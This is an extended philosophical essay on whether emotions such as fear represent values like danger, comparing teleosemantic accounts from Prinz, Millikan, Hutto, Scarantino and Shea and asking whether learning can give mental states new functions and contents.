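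A better answer starts with how fear differs from the frog's state. One short description covers what frogs snap at, but no description of appearances covers snakes, drops and looming shadows, let alone exams. Behaviour varies too. A frightened animal may freeze, run or climb, but these responses all tend to make it safer. So mentioning danger helps to explain what an individual animal does now, whereas mentioning nutrients does not help to explain the child's choice.

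This answer would be much stronger if fear also followed danger when danger occurs without its usual signs, or the signs without danger, but it doesn't always. People with a snake phobia often go on avoiding snakes they don't believe are dangerous, rather like a child who enjoys artificial sweetener. An animal that stopped fearing a kind of snake after finding it harmless would be better evidence that fear represents danger. Learning therefore matters to this dispute even if natural selection gave fear its function, because what an animal can learn to fear, or to stop fearing, is evidence of what its fear responds to.

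Even if this reply succeeds, it may not give the philosophers of emotion everything they hoped for, because fear could represent danger in Millikan's sense without justifying a belief in danger as directly as sight justifies a belief about shape. Schroeter and colleagues allow that emotions can still be evidence about values, since emotions reliably accompany values. Teleosemantic theorists can accept this limit because their theory is about what emotions represent, not how far we should trust them.

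### Could the same feeling have represented something else?

On Prinz's theory, fear represents danger because of its history, not because of how it feels. If some creatures' hearts slowed and their muscles went limp whenever a predator came near, and this had saved their ancestors because predators ignored animals that seemed dead, their limp, heavy feeling would represent danger. In creatures with a different history, the same feeling might represent loss. The objection is that this makes the link between a feeling and the value it represents arbitrary, like the link between the word "dog" and dogs. To the woman at the gate, her fear seems to be part of what makes the dog look threatening and running look sensible, rather than an arbitrary sign.

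Matthew Ratcliffe made a related complaint in 2008, which Hutto discusses in *Truly Enactive Emotion* (2012). Ratcliffe thinks Prinz completely separates what an emotion is about from what it is like to have it, and that a theory that would work equally well for smoke alarms cannot tell us much about emotional experience. In *The elements of emotion* (2017), Brockman raises a similar question about the body. He asks why crying can be part of being sad about a rejection, while a toothache that happens to occur at the same time cannot. Brockman thinks this question is most pressing for theories like James's and Prinz's, which explain emotions by bodily states alone.

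The best reply is that the bodily changes in fear help an animal deal with danger, so they are not an arbitrary sign of it. Hufendiek makes a similar point, denying that the pattern is "just some random output" and tracing it to an adaptive history. A racing heart supplies blood to the muscles an animal needs to escape. The word "dog" does not help anyone deal with dogs, nor does a toothache help anyone deal with a rejection. The imaginary creatures survived predators by going limp, so they show that more than one bodily pattern can suit danger, which does not make the pattern arbitrary.

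This reply explains why the heart should race in danger, but it is less clear why perceiving a racing heart should feel like being threatened. A runner's heart races too, and she may feel wonderful. The reply also works better for fear and disgust than for envy or shame, where it is hard to see how a change in the body would help with the situation.

But an arbitrary sign can still represent something, as words do, so the objection does not refute Prinz's main conclusion. It does count against the claim that the feeling alone reveals the danger to us, but Prinz's argument does not need that claim. Hutto similarly replies to Ratcliffe that what a feeling is like and what it is about could be connected even if they are different things with different explanations.

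### Being about danger without being true or false

Hutto agrees with Prinz that our basic emotions evolved to respond to core relational themes, but he does not think this makes them representations. A state may have spread because danger reliably causes it and it tends to produce flight. Hutto thinks this gives the state the function of guiding what an animal does, but not of representing how things are. The monkey's fear is directed at danger and is misplaced when there is none, but it is not false. He calls this approach teleosemiotics and describes it as teleosemantics without the semantics.

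If Hutto is right, Schroeter and colleagues' test matters much less, because the whole body's response can be directed at the danger and nobody has to find an item in the monkey that stands for it. Hutto's reply to the comparison with smoke alarms is that alarms are not living things that maintain themselves, and that people differ from simpler organisms both in what sets off their responses and in what the responses are.

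Hutto still has to say why the monkey's fear is directed at danger and not at snakes, since he wants this directedness to be determinate. He follows Prinz in appealing to what mattered to our ancestors. That is close to Millikan's answer, so denying that fear can be true or false does not remove the problem of indeterminacy.

Mann and Pain reply to a more general version of the argument, which Hutto later developed with Erik Myin. They distinguish two requirements in it. The first is that a representation can be true or false. The second is that it presents its object in one way and not another. The woman at the gate, for example, thinks of one animal both as "whatever just barked" and as "my neighbour's old pet", without realising that these are the same. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics must meet the first requirement and does, because a signal that is supposed to correspond to something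 can fail to. They argue that teleosemanticists can reject the second, because Millikan has another way of explaining cases like the woman's.

They defend only Millikan, though. They accept that the objection may apply to theories that build content from a correlation plus a function, such as Neander's and Dretske's. Prinz's rule comes from Dretske, so his account is more exposed to Hutto's criticism than Millikan's is.

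In the monkey's case, Hutto and Millikan differ little in practice. Both hold that its fear is supposed to occur when there is danger, and that something has gone wrong when it occurs without any. They disagree about whether to call this an error about the world. The answer matters more for people, whose emotions influence what they believe.

### Danger as something to act on

Hufendiek still treats emotions as representations but ties them more closely to action. Hufendiek's *Embodied Emotions* (2016) describes them as embodied, action-oriented representations, meaning simple ones that guide behaviour without concepts or judgements. Hufendiek holds that bodily reactions themselves are part of what makes an emotion about something, whereas Prinz holds that the brain's perception of the body carries the content.

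On this view, emotions represent affordances, which are possibilities that the surroundings offer to a creature with a particular body and particular skills. For example, a thin branch is a place to sit for a monkey but not for a cow. Danger is a harmful affordance. It depends on the animal's body and skills, but not on whether the animal is afraid. Hufendiek thinks danger must have existed before fear, because animals evolve a response to something only if it has put selective pressure on them. This commits the theory to treating values as real features of the world, at least for creatures that can live or die.

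A sceptic might say that it was snakes and falls that killed animals, and that "danger" is only our name for such things. Hufendiek can reply that selection depended on how the snake affected a monkey's survival, whatever its other properties. This is a good reason to mention danger when explaining how fear evolved, but it does not answer the question about the ice cream, which was about what explains an individual's behaviour now.

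Survival cannot explain every emotion's content. Envy is about goods that someone else does not deserve, and guilt is about breaking a rule, so neither makes sense without social norms. Hufendiek therefore holds that some affordances matter by biological standards and others by social ones. Emotions also form patterns. In an example from the philosopher Bennett Helm, someone who is proud of a precious vase will worry about it during parties and be angry if anyone throws a ball near it. Hufendiek explains this pattern at least partly by how affordances are related to one another and to the person, not solely by a judgement that the vase is valuable.

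Hufendiek avoids appealing to judgements to explain emotions, partly because emotions seem to appear before children can make judgements. A mother describes how her eight-month-old son crawls across the room, pulls himself up on his toy box, bangs on it and turns to give her a big smile. If this is pride, then pride cannot require reasoning about whether one deserves praise. But the boy might only be enjoying himself and sharing that enjoyment with his mother.

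Prinz has moved in a similar direction. In *An Enactivist Theory of Emotional Content* (2017), he and Daniel Shargel connect an emotion's content with possibilities for action instead of treating the emotion as a detector of core relational themes. Enactivists hold that creatures help create the meaning their surroundings have for them. On this view, fear changes the body, which changes what a person is ready to do, and so fear helps create the possibilities it presents. Hufendiek's affordances, by contrast, exist before the emotion.

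This makes the link between feeling and content less arbitrary, because a body ready to run does make running more available. But it also makes mistakes harder to explain. When the woman at the gate becomes afraid, she is readier to run, even though the dog is harmless. If her fear presents only that readiness, it is accurate. To say that she has made a mistake, the theory needs some standard that her fear did not create, such as whether running would do her any good, and that would bring back something like danger.

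### Describing and commanding at once

Scarantino (2014), in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, argues that Prinz gets the connection between emotion and action wrong. On Prinz's theory, an emotion includes a perception of the body and an inner signal that amounts to "more of this" or "less of this", where "this" is the emotion. A person who is afraid of a tiger therefore has the goal of no longer feeling afraid. But a calming pill would achieve that goal, and so would running at the tiger and dying quickly. Frightened people instead try to get away from the tiger. Prinz could answer that fear also readies the body for escape, which makes some actions much easier than others. But then the readiness explains what they do, and the goal of feeling better explains very little.

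Following the psychologist Nico Frijda, Scarantino proposes that fear is a readiness to seek safety that takes control of a person by interrupting other activities, holding attention, persisting through distractions and preparing the body. The goal is safety and not flight, because a frightened person may also freeze, shut a door or phone for help. A "call to flee" would therefore be too narrow a description even of the command that fear carries.

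To show that fear is more than a belief and a desire, Scarantino imagines two men at a circus where a tiger has escaped. Both believe that the tiger is dangerous and want to avoid it. One is a trained soldier who calmly picks up a child, walks quickly to the exit and, finding it locked, stands still. The other forgets where the exit is, tramples the child and climbs a tree that the tiger can easily reach. Only the second man acts out of fear. The example supports Scarantino's claim, but it does not show that fear is a tendency to act, because a defender of Prinz could say that the men differ in what they feel.

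Scarantino accepts Prinz's account of how emotions represent facts, but adds that they also represent goals. On his definition, an emotion has the function of achieving a certain goal while correlating with a certain core relational theme. Fear has the function of achieving safety in the presence of danger because selection favoured it for doing so in the past. If there is no danger, fear is defective. Fear is therefore both descriptive and directive, like the beaver's splash, so we don't have to choose between "danger" and "get safe" as its content.

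On this theory, emotions need not differ in how they affect the body, which helps with emotions such as shame that may have no bodily pattern of their own. Scarantino can distinguish shame from guilt even if they feel the same. Shame is a tendency to hide a flawed self after failing to live up to an ideal, and guilt is a tendency to make up for a wrong. The theory also fits well with natural selection. In *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, a later survey, Scarantino observes that selection depends on what organisms do, so a theory that identifies emotions with feelings has to explain how the feelings affect behaviour.

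Scarantino's account is less convincing for sadness. He gives sadness the goal of not engaging with the world and joy the goal of engaging with it, and both goals are very general. It is fairly clear how seeking safety helps an animal in danger, but much less clear how withdrawing from everything helps an animal that has suffered a loss. Without an account of that benefit, the definition does not show that sadness represents loss rather than, say, exhaustion. Some psychologists also doubt that particular emotions have specialised mechanisms at all. They think emotions arise from general abilities, such as categorisation. If they are right, there may be no fear mechanism for selection to have given a function, which would also be a problem for Prinz.

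Scarantino's claim that emotions both describe and command faces another difficulty. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if teleosemantic theorists say that simple representations do both, their other principles commit them to saying the same of all representations. Yet a belief that it rained in Rome last year does not seem to command anything. Scarantino's claim concerns only emotions, but he supports it with Millikan's idea, so he would have to show that he can use that idea without extending it to all representations.

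Adding a goal also doesn't fully settle why fear represents danger and not snakes. The matching theme is danger if the goal is safety, but a snake if the goal is distance from a snake. Because the choice of theme depends on the choice of goal, and vice versa, neither can justify the other. The variety of things that frighten an animal, and of things it does in response, supports the more general pair, safety and danger. This is the same evidence that supported Millikan's rule against the sceptics.

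### What carries the content, and could learning change it?

The theories differ on what carries the content, what the content is and where it comes from.

| Theory | What carries the content | What fear's content is | Whether learning may fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz's 2004 theory | The brain's perception of bodily changes | Danger | Yes, learning or evolution |
| Hutto | Nothing carries truth-conditional content; the whole response is directed at something | No truth conditions, but directed at danger | Social practices are needed for truth-conditional content |
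| Hufendiek | The bodily response as well as the brain | A harmful affordance | Culture as well as evolution shapes emotions |
| Shargel and Prinz | The emotional state of the body | Possibilities for action that the emotion helps to create | It could, by changing what a person is ready to do |
| Scarantino | A tendency to act that takes control | Danger, together with the goal of safety | Cultural selection may; individual learning only if it counts as selection |

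The entry on learning for Shargel and Prinz is an inference from their view of content. If fear presents what a person is ready to do, a woman who learns to calm dogs may come to have a different fear, because her body now prepares for something else. This does not require her training to give the fear a new function.

On the other theories, history matters more, and social emotions are hard to explain without considering learning. Hufendiek leaves open whether guilt and jealousy evolved, but holds that they are about social norms. Many norms are too recent for natural selection to have shaped a response to them. If guilt represents the breaking of such a norm, either it represents rule-breaking in general and learning only supplies the rules, or learning or culture gave it a more specific content.

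Scarantino's definition allows the second option. It requires only that past success explain why some selection process favoured the emotion, and he mentions cultural selection alongside natural selection. A custom of feeling ashamed in certain situations might spread through a society because it helped the people who followed it. But when a child comes to fear dogs after a single bite, her new fear has no past success yet, and it was not selected over any alternatives.

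## Can learning give a state a function it did not inherit?

A child who becomes afraid of dogs after one bite inherited the ability to feel fear and to learn, but her ancestors never met the dog that bit her, and some may never have met any dog. If only the natural selection of genes could create functions, it is hard to see how anything she learns could represent more than what mattered to her ancestors. Thoughts about traffic lights and microwave ovens raise the same difficulty, because these things are too recent for us to have evolved states for detecting them. Philosophers call this the problem of novel contents.

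Learning might create functions by itself, much as natural selection does. Alternatively, natural selection might be the only source of functions, and evolved learning mechanisms might pass their functions on to whatever they produce. The two views have similar implications for most animals, but different ones for addiction, some learned fears, and any creature that learns without having evolved to do so.

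### A rat in a new cage

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a cage that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One neuron in the rat's brain fires at red things and another fires at blue things. Each connects through a synapse to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. At first the rat tries to eat things of both colours. Because only the red things provide food, the brain keeps the red neuron's synapse and eliminates the blue neuron's. From then on the rat tries to eat only red things.

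The rat's ancestors need never have eaten anything red. Does activity at the surviving synapse represent something, and if so, what?

Prinz's rule for simple learned concepts is that they represent what first produced them, provided it also reliably causes them. In the rat's case that was something red and edible, and whether eating it did the rat any good does not matter. If the rat's first red thing had instead been a plastic toy lying on a crumb, the state could still represent red things, since the toy was red. But it could not represent red food, however many meals the rat later got from it, because red food did not help form it. The rule therefore seems to give too much weight to how the learning began.

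### Recruiting an indicator

Dretske thought that a learned state gets its content from the function that learning gives it. In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room cools. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its shape indicates the temperature, and this gives the strip the function of indicating temperature. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that conditioning can take the engineer's place. The rat's red neuron indicated something before the rat learned anything, and learning then gave the neuron control over feeding. If learning did so because of what the neuron indicated, the neuron now has the function of indicating that thing, and it misrepresents when it fires in that thing's absence.

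Dretske's account explains how a state can acquire a function within one lifetime without a designer. But everything red in this cage is edible, so the neuron indicates redness and food equally well. The presence of food explains why feeding succeeds, while redness explains how the neuron detects the food. The account needs a reason to choose one of them as what the neuron represents. The same problem arose with the frog's small dark specks.

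Dretske's strict definition of indication is also a problem because it allows no exceptions, while animals learn from much less reliable signs. A pigeon will keep pecking a button that delivers grain only some of the time. Dretske could require only a good correlation, as many later theorists do. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that suggests a better theory.

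Two years before the book, Dretske had used learning for a different purpose, to explain how a state can represent a distant thing and not just its signs. Suppose an animal detects a poison by its smell. The resulting state might represent only the smell. If the animal can also detect the poison by colour and taste, the state might represent "this smell, or that colour, or that taste". But if the animal can keep learning new signs, no fixed list of signs will describe what the state responds to over the animal's life. Dretske suggested that the poison is the only thing the state indicates throughout.

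The idea is attractive in the case of fear, since people keep learning to fear new things, and these things seem to have danger in common. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, objects that the idea does not make misrepresentation possible. One reason for doubt is that the state can always be taken to represent every sign the animal could ever learn to respond to. That list does not change during the animal's life, and it includes misleading signs as well as good ones, so a state that represents the whole list is never wrong.

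### Learning as a kind of selection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemantic theorists generally allow that functions can come from ordinary natural selection or from "some other natural process of selection". Papineau and Millikan proposed in the 1980s that trial-and-error learning is such a process. Justin Garson later extended the idea to the brain. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), he points out that one brain region helps people read and others help them play Tetris, although neither activity is old enough for genes to have spread because of it.

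On Garson and Papineau's account, a trait's function is whatever effect caused it to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals. One synapse in the rat's brain outlasted the other because it led the rat to feed on red things and so to eat. Causing the rat to feed is therefore the synapse's function. Feeding succeeds only if something edible is in front of the rat, so on Millikan's and Papineau's rule, activity at the synapse represents food. If the rat bites a piece of red plastic, it has made a mistake.

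On Neander's rule, the synapse's activity represents redness instead, so a rat that bites red plastic has represented the plastic correctly. Both sides agree about which effect explains why the synapse survived. Garson and Papineau lean towards the view that the activity represents food, but their main claim is that new representations can arise through learning on either view.

They also argue that real brains work somewhat like this. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would eagerly stimulate certain regions of their own brains. Later work traced the effect to midbrain neurons that release dopamine, mainly when a reward is unexpected. The details are unsettled, but one plausible view is that the dopamine strengthens whichever synapses had just helped to produce the rewarded behaviour. Those synapses would then last because they had helped to produce it.

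Rosa Cao doubts that a single synapse could represent food, because a neuron has access only to the chemicals its neighbours release. At most, its activity could carry a message about those neighbours. Garson and Papineau answer that content depends on what feeding requires to succeed, which is food, not a chemical between two neurons. In any case, they allow the same account to apply to long pathways and large groups of synapses.

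Some changes in the brain do not fit this pattern. Garson (2012) contrasts neural selection with neural construction, in which activity builds a new connection without eliminating a rival. A rat could also learn to eat red things through construction. On the selection account, the new connection would then have no function, even though it produced the same behavior as a selected one.

### Rocks on a beach

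Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, argues that selection requires copying as well as the retention of some items and the loss of others. Waves wear down the soft rocks on a beach sooner than the hard ones, so eventually mostly hard rocks remain. Their hardness explains why they are still there, but we would not say that its function is to resist waves. Kingsbury calls this mere sorting. In selection, earlier items leave descendants that resemble them, and those descendants exist partly because of what the shared features did for the earlier items.

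Kingsbury accepts that operant conditioning may qualify. If a pigeon's pecks at a button bring food, it pecks more often, and later pecks may count as descendants of earlier ones. Most human learning looks very different. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France, for example, may never have considered another city. A gardener who spends five years testing seedlings and soils comes closer, because each promising hypothesis leads to a modified one. But the hypothesis that finally works becomes a belief without producing successors, so it only survives, as the rocks do.

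Papineau's example was a child who learns to say "blue" because adults approve when she gets it right. Kingsbury replies that infants can tell colours apart at four months, long before anyone could reward them for naming one, so the approval teaches the child at most something about the word. Even if learning selects concepts, a belief does not inherit a function just by containing concepts that have functions. If the blade, cog and handle of a can-opener came together by accident, the parts would have functions but the whole device would not. Likewise, fear, on Prinz's account, cannot get its function just by being a perception of a heart and muscles that have functions.

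Garson and Papineau accept that synapses don't copy themselves, although Artiga had suggested in *Learning and Selection Processes* (2010) that learning can fit the model of reproduction. They compare a synapse that helps its neuron form more synapses to a first child who brings her mother so much joy that the mother has another. The first child helped bring about the second but is not her parent. But they think the demand for copying is arbitrary, and that if something is there because it outlasted a rival, this should also be able to give it a function.

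They exclude the rocks by saying that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. A hard rock on a beach has no effect on how fast a soft one wears away. They add that selection is often cumulative. An eye is the result of many improvements, each building on earlier ones, whereas the waves only sort the rocks once. Something similar to cumulative selection can happen in the brain. When nerve fibres from a zebrafish's eye compete for space, a winning fibre can grow new branches and compete elsewhere.

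Cumulative selection can't be a strict requirement, though, as Garson and Papineau recognise. In the nineteenth century, dark peppered moths replaced pale ones around Manchester as soot blackened their surroundings. That was a simple change in the frequency of one trait, but most people would say the dark wings had the function of camouflage. So the requirement that the items belong to a population must be the main reason for excluding the rocks.

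### Does the reply work?

Critics soon described cases in which rocks do interact. Neander suggested a pile in which waves knock hard rocks against soft ones and wear the soft ones away. Garson answered that most members of a real population affect one another, while each rock in a large pile affects only its neighbours. But Roloff (2023) points out in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* that all the rocks in a pile of three are neighbours. Brandon Conley proposed a machine that keeps throwing the rocks into one another.

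In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) concedes that his earlier definition included such rocks. He now requires the members of a population to affect one another through their use of a common resource. Two mice that race for the same pellet meet this condition, because whichever eats it leaves none for the other. A mouse that falls off a ledge and injures another does not meet it, and neither do rocks that damage one another in a machine, because these effects don't come from using a common resource.

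Garson also has a good answer to those who think only copying can solve the problem. Some clay crystals may grow and split in a way that amounts to natural selection, and a machine could make more copies of smooth ball bearings than of rough ones. Neither the crystals nor the smoothness of the bearings seems to have a function in the sense that hearts do. So a theory that requires copying still has to exclude some unwanted cases.

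The new condition excludes rocks, but it doesn't clearly cover the rat's synapses. In Garson and Papineau's example, the rat loses the blue synapse because blue things were not food, which could have happened even if the red synapse had never existed. Real synapses do sometimes compete for limited resources, and some neuroscientists describe dopamine as adjusting a competition between inputs. But then whether a learned state has a function depends on brain chemistry. Suppose two rats learn the same thing from the same meals, but one rat's synapses draw on a shared supply of some substance, while the other's grow or shrink independently. Garson's condition would give the surviving synapse a function only in the rat with the shared supply, although in both rats the synapse survived because it led to food.

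Roloff finds it hard to say where such a population would end. Two neurons compete with each other and with other cells in the same brain, and their survival depends on that of the whole animal, which competes with other animals. Garson now defines a population as individuals of the same type that share a resource, which excludes some of these cases. This definition still includes many neurons besides the two whose competition is supposed to explain what the rat learned.

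Roloff also thinks that functions based on persistence are at best marginal. Persistence explains only why a particular thing is still there, while natural selection explains how a trait spread. This difference matters less for learning. To understand why this rat feeds at the sight of red, we need to know why its brain kept this connection, not how such connections spread among rats.

A simpler difference between the rocks and the synapses is feedback. The food that the rat got by feeding changed its tendency to feed, so the effect acted back on its cause. Nothing like this happens to a rock, whether or not it has rivals. Garson and Papineau mention such a feedback loop when they explain why classical conditioning does not fit their model. Feedback may do more to explain learned functions than competition does.

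### Outcomes that feedback keeps in place

Nicholas Shea's account relies directly on feedback. On his definition, a system has a stabilised function if producing some outcome has systematically helped such systems to evolve, helped an organism to survive, or, through learning, strengthened the system's disposition to produce it. A toddler who claps and sees her parent smile may clap again for the smile. Making the parent smile is then a function of her clapping, regardless of what her ancestors did. For the rat, the function is to get food when something red appears, and this requires neither copying nor rival synapses.

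Shea defends his list of processes, which might seem chosen just to exclude rocks, by arguing that these processes tend to produce a particular kind of system. Such a system reaches the same outcome in response to different inputs and in different conditions, and has internal states that correlate with the things it needs to deal with. For example, a rat can get to a red berry from several corners of its cage. Where learning and this kind of flexibility occur together, saying what the internal states represent helps explain why the rat succeeds. Hard rocks have no such flexibility, so describing them as representing anything would explain nothing further.

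This is a better way to exclude the rocks, because it doesn't depend on whether one synapse deprived another of something. It also requires more than Garson and Papineau do, since a connection that produced one fixed movement in response to one input might survive because of its effects without representing anything. If the rat behaves flexibly, Shea's approach favours food over redness as the content, because getting food strengthened the rat's behaviour and the presence of food at the right place explains why it worked.

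### What an evolved mechanism passes on

Millikan's alternative is that something can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, which she calls a derived function. Her example is a chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism with the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something of an unusual yellow, the mechanism's function is then to make the skin that yellow. The yellow skin has the function of hiding the chameleon there, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour before.

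Roloff applies the same idea to learning. Animals have inherited a mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour. In the rat, this mechanism therefore had the function of strengthening the connection between red things and feeding, and that connection has the derived function of making the rat feed when it sees red. We can say this without deciding whether the rat's synapses formed a population.

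Derived functions can explain more than trial-and-error learning. If people have an evolved ability to form beliefs from what they hear and read, then a belief that Paris is the capital of France can get its function from that ability, though it never competed with another belief. Kingsbury ends her paper by pointing teleosemantic theorists towards this option. Garson and Papineau grant that it could explain novel contents even if learning never created functions by itself.

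The more specialised a learning mechanism is, the more precise the derived functions it can confer. Shea's example is infants, who look at faces more than at other things and soon learn to recognise particular people. If the mechanism behind this evolved to keep track of people by their faces, the state it produces when a baby gets to know her aunt has the function of tracking her aunt. Classical conditioning is much more general. Shea thinks its evolved function requires only that a new association track something useful that goes with a certain pattern, which leaves many possible contents.

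Every familiar mechanism for learning by selection is itself a product of evolution, so in most cases both accounts give a learned state the same function. Garson and Papineau therefore look for a case in which learning gives something a function that the learning mechanism could not have passed on. Addictive drugs can make the brain release dopamine without benefiting the animal. The dopamine strengthens the behaviour that led to the drug, so the animal seeks the drug again. Garson and Papineau say this behaviour has the function of getting the drug. That can't be a derived function, because the learning mechanism evolved to produce behaviour that leads to things like food.

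Their argument rests largely on how natural it sounds to say that drug-seeking has a function. A follower of Millikan could just as easily call it an unfortunate side effect. Harriet Fagerberg objects that the wider notion of function leads to conflicts, since the reward system would have an inherited function of pursuing food and a learned function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson accepts this but replies that conflicts also arise in ordinary evolution. Among water striders, sexual aggression may benefit an individual male but harm his group. Such conflicts are not a serious objection, but the addiction example does not show that learned functions exist.

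The two accounts differ more sharply over an imaginary case in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a perfect copy of an ordinary rat. The copy has no ancestors, so its learning mechanism has no inherited function to pass on. If all learned functions were derived, its learned states would still represent nothing after a year in the cage. On Shea's account, the rat represents nothing at first but begins to do so as feedback shapes its behaviour. Millikan also allows that repeated behaviour can acquire a function through conditioning, so on her view the swamp rat's feeding could have a function, although its synapses could not have derived functions.

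Shea uses cases like this to show what his theory implies, not as evidence for it, but there is a good reason to agree with him here. After a year in the cage, the swamp rat and an ordinary rat both go to red things because of the same meals, and both bite the plastic because of the same error. The ordinary rat's ancestry explains why it can learn, but it's hard to see why what it has learned should need that ancestry to represent anything.

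### A bite is not a reward

Learned fear is a harder case, because it often involves classical conditioning. Suppose a dog barks and then bites a child who was walking past. Nothing she did caused the bite or protected her from it, but the next bark frightens her. The accounts differ on whether what she learned has a function or a content of its own. The table's verdicts on the swamp rat and the child come from applying each account's rule, although not every theorist discusses these cases.

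| Account | Ordinary rat after several meals | Swamp rat after several meals | Child after one bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz's rule for learned concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the bite produced a new state |
| Dretske | Yes | Yes | Only if barking really did indicate danger |
| Garson and Papineau | Yes, through selection | Yes, through selection | Only a derived function |
| Derived functions alone | Yes | No | Yes |
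| Shea | Yes, through feedback | Yes, through feedback | Only a vague derived function, until she acts on it |

Garson and Papineau discuss a dog that hears a bell before each meal and learns to expect food. The neurons that respond to the bell become connected to those that respond to food because they fire together, whether or not the connection has any good effect. Learning has not selected the connection, because no feedback strengthens it for its results. They conclude that the connection has only a derived function. It represents that food will follow the bell, because natural selection gave animals a mechanism for picking up such regularities.

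If the child learned in the same way, the new connection in her brain represents something like "barking will be followed by a bite". So this part of her fear depends on an evolved mechanism, even on an account that treats learning as a source of functions. A creature without such a mechanism could undergo the same bite and brain change, but the new connection would have no function unless later feedback gave it one.

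A derived function lets the child be wrong from the start, so what she learned is not second-rate. Suppose a bee stung her while a harmless dog was barking, and she now expects pain whenever a dog barks. The mechanism worked normally but picked up a coincidence, so the connection misrepresents what barking leads to. On an account based on past success, the connection could not yet misrepresent anything, because it has had no successes.

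If the child had reached out to pat the dog, the bite would also have taught her not to do that. Roloff discusses a similar example from Garson, in which an octopus sees a crab and two synapses are equally likely to control what it does next. One makes it attack and the other makes it retreat. It attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the attack synapse. Garson says that the retreat synapse now has the function of making the octopus retreat from crabs, because that effect explains why it outlasted the attack synapse.

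But the octopus has not retreated yet. The retreat synapse survived because the other one did harm, not because of anything it had done. Garson could say that the synapse gets its function later, once the octopus has retreated from a few crabs unharmed. Shea's definition handles the example more easily, because he allows the bad results of doing otherwise to stabilise a behaviour. A rat that has to swim until it finds a hidden platform learns to reach it sooner, since swimming is unpleasant. In the same way, the pain of attacking could give the octopus's tendency to retreat a function, and the state that produces the retreat might represent a crab that will hurt the octopus, or simply danger.

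Once the child starts avoiding dogs, her behaviour has consequences too. Suppose she crosses the road whenever she hears a bark, and each time her fear fades. If the relief strengthens the habit, it will do so just as much when the dog is harmless. The learned function of crossing would then be to reduce her fear, not to keep her safe, much as Garson and Papineau think that an addict's behaviour has the function of getting the drug. To connect her habit with danger, we would have to go back to her ancestors, because what frightened them could often hurt them. The child's own relief may therefore not be enough to explain why her state represents danger, even though the rat's own meals do explain why its learned state represents food.

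## Does learning change what an emotion represents or only what triggers it?

If the bitten child's own relief does not connect her fear with danger, perhaps her fear was about danger before she met a dog. Loud noises and sudden drops already frightened her, and after the bite barking did too. In that case, learning gave her fear a new trigger without changing what it represents.

Learning might sometimes change what an emotion represents as well as what triggers it. Suppose a woman finds out that her husband has a lover. Her heart pounds and her face goes hot, much as they would if a colleague had insulted her, but most people would call her jealous and not just angry. If her anger has come to represent infidelity through learning, this change in content is called recalibration. Learning might even create a new emotion, with a bodily pattern that no evolved emotion has, to represent something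 that mattered to none of our ancestors.

These possibilities differ in what counts as a mistake. If the child has only a new trigger for an old fear, she makes a mistake whenever she fears a harmless dog. If the woman's anger now represents infidelity, it is mistaken when her husband has been faithful, even if he has insulted her in some other way. For an emotion built from scratch, only the history of the learning could determine what counts as a mistake.

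### How anger could become jealousy

Prinz developed his account of recalibration in response to Paul Griffiths, who argued that emotions are too varied to form a single scientific category. Jealousy, for example, seems to involve ideas of infidelity, sex and entitlement. No basic emotion, such as anger or disgust, contains these ideas, so blending basic emotions cannot produce them. The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that some emotions combine a basic emotion with a belief. Jealousy might then be anger together with the judgement that one's lover has been unfaithful. Prinz finds this inelegant because he wants every emotion to be a perception of the body, and on this proposal some would be perceptions plus judgements.

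Prinz borrows Dretske's idea that a state which evolved for one use can acquire another. Coughing evolved to clear the throat, but a spy might cough to let an accomplice know that the microfilm has been delivered. Prinz suggests that a bodily perception that normally represents a demeaning offence can likewise represent infidelity when the right judgement controls it. Just as the spy's cough can still clear the throat, the jealous woman's state is still anger. It represents both that someone has demeaned her and that her husband has been unfaithful.

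But judgements often set off anger. If Jones is furious when she learns that she has lost her job, why isn't "job-loss rage" an emotion in its own right? Part of Prinz's answer is that English happens to have a word for jealousy but none for rage at losing a job. He also thinks that a single outburst is not enough. Jones's anger comes to represent the loss of a job only if judgements of that kind reliably cause it, which requires a lasting link in memory between such judgements and her body's response.

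Prinz calls this link a calibration file, a set of representations in long-term memory that can each trigger the same or a similar bodily response. The jealous woman's file might contain the thought that her husband has been unfaithful, the thought that he is staying unusually late at work, and the smell of an unfamiliar perfume on his shirt. When she smells the perfume, her body changes, and her brain's perception of that change is her jealousy. Her jealousy represents infidelity, the more abstract property that everything in the file tracks together, rather than perfume or late nights.

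The file is also why Prinz treats the judgement as a cause of jealousy and not as a part of it. The judgement isn't always present when the emotion is. The perfume may set off the woman's jealousy one day and a late meeting the next, and no single thought has to occur both times. The two episodes share a bodily state and what that state represents. This counters an objection Prinz expects, that the distinction is a verbal trick because the judgement seems to be there whenever the emotion is.

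On this account, basic emotions also have calibration files. Natural selection disposes us to form a file for fear that includes loud noises, sudden loss of support, darkness, insects and snakes. Basic and non-basic emotions are therefore the same kind of state and differ mainly in where their files come from.

### Has anger really changed its content?

The spy's cough shows that something can keep an old function while acquiring a new use, but it doesn't show that one state can have two contents, because clearing the throat is a function and not a content. The cough also means that the microfilm has arrived only because the accomplice will take it that way, and it isn't obvious what in the jealous woman corresponds to the accomplice. A follower of Millikan would look for something that uses the feeling. If the feeling makes her search her husband's pockets, for example, the search helps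 her only if he has something to hide. Prinz's account of calibration files does not require any such use.

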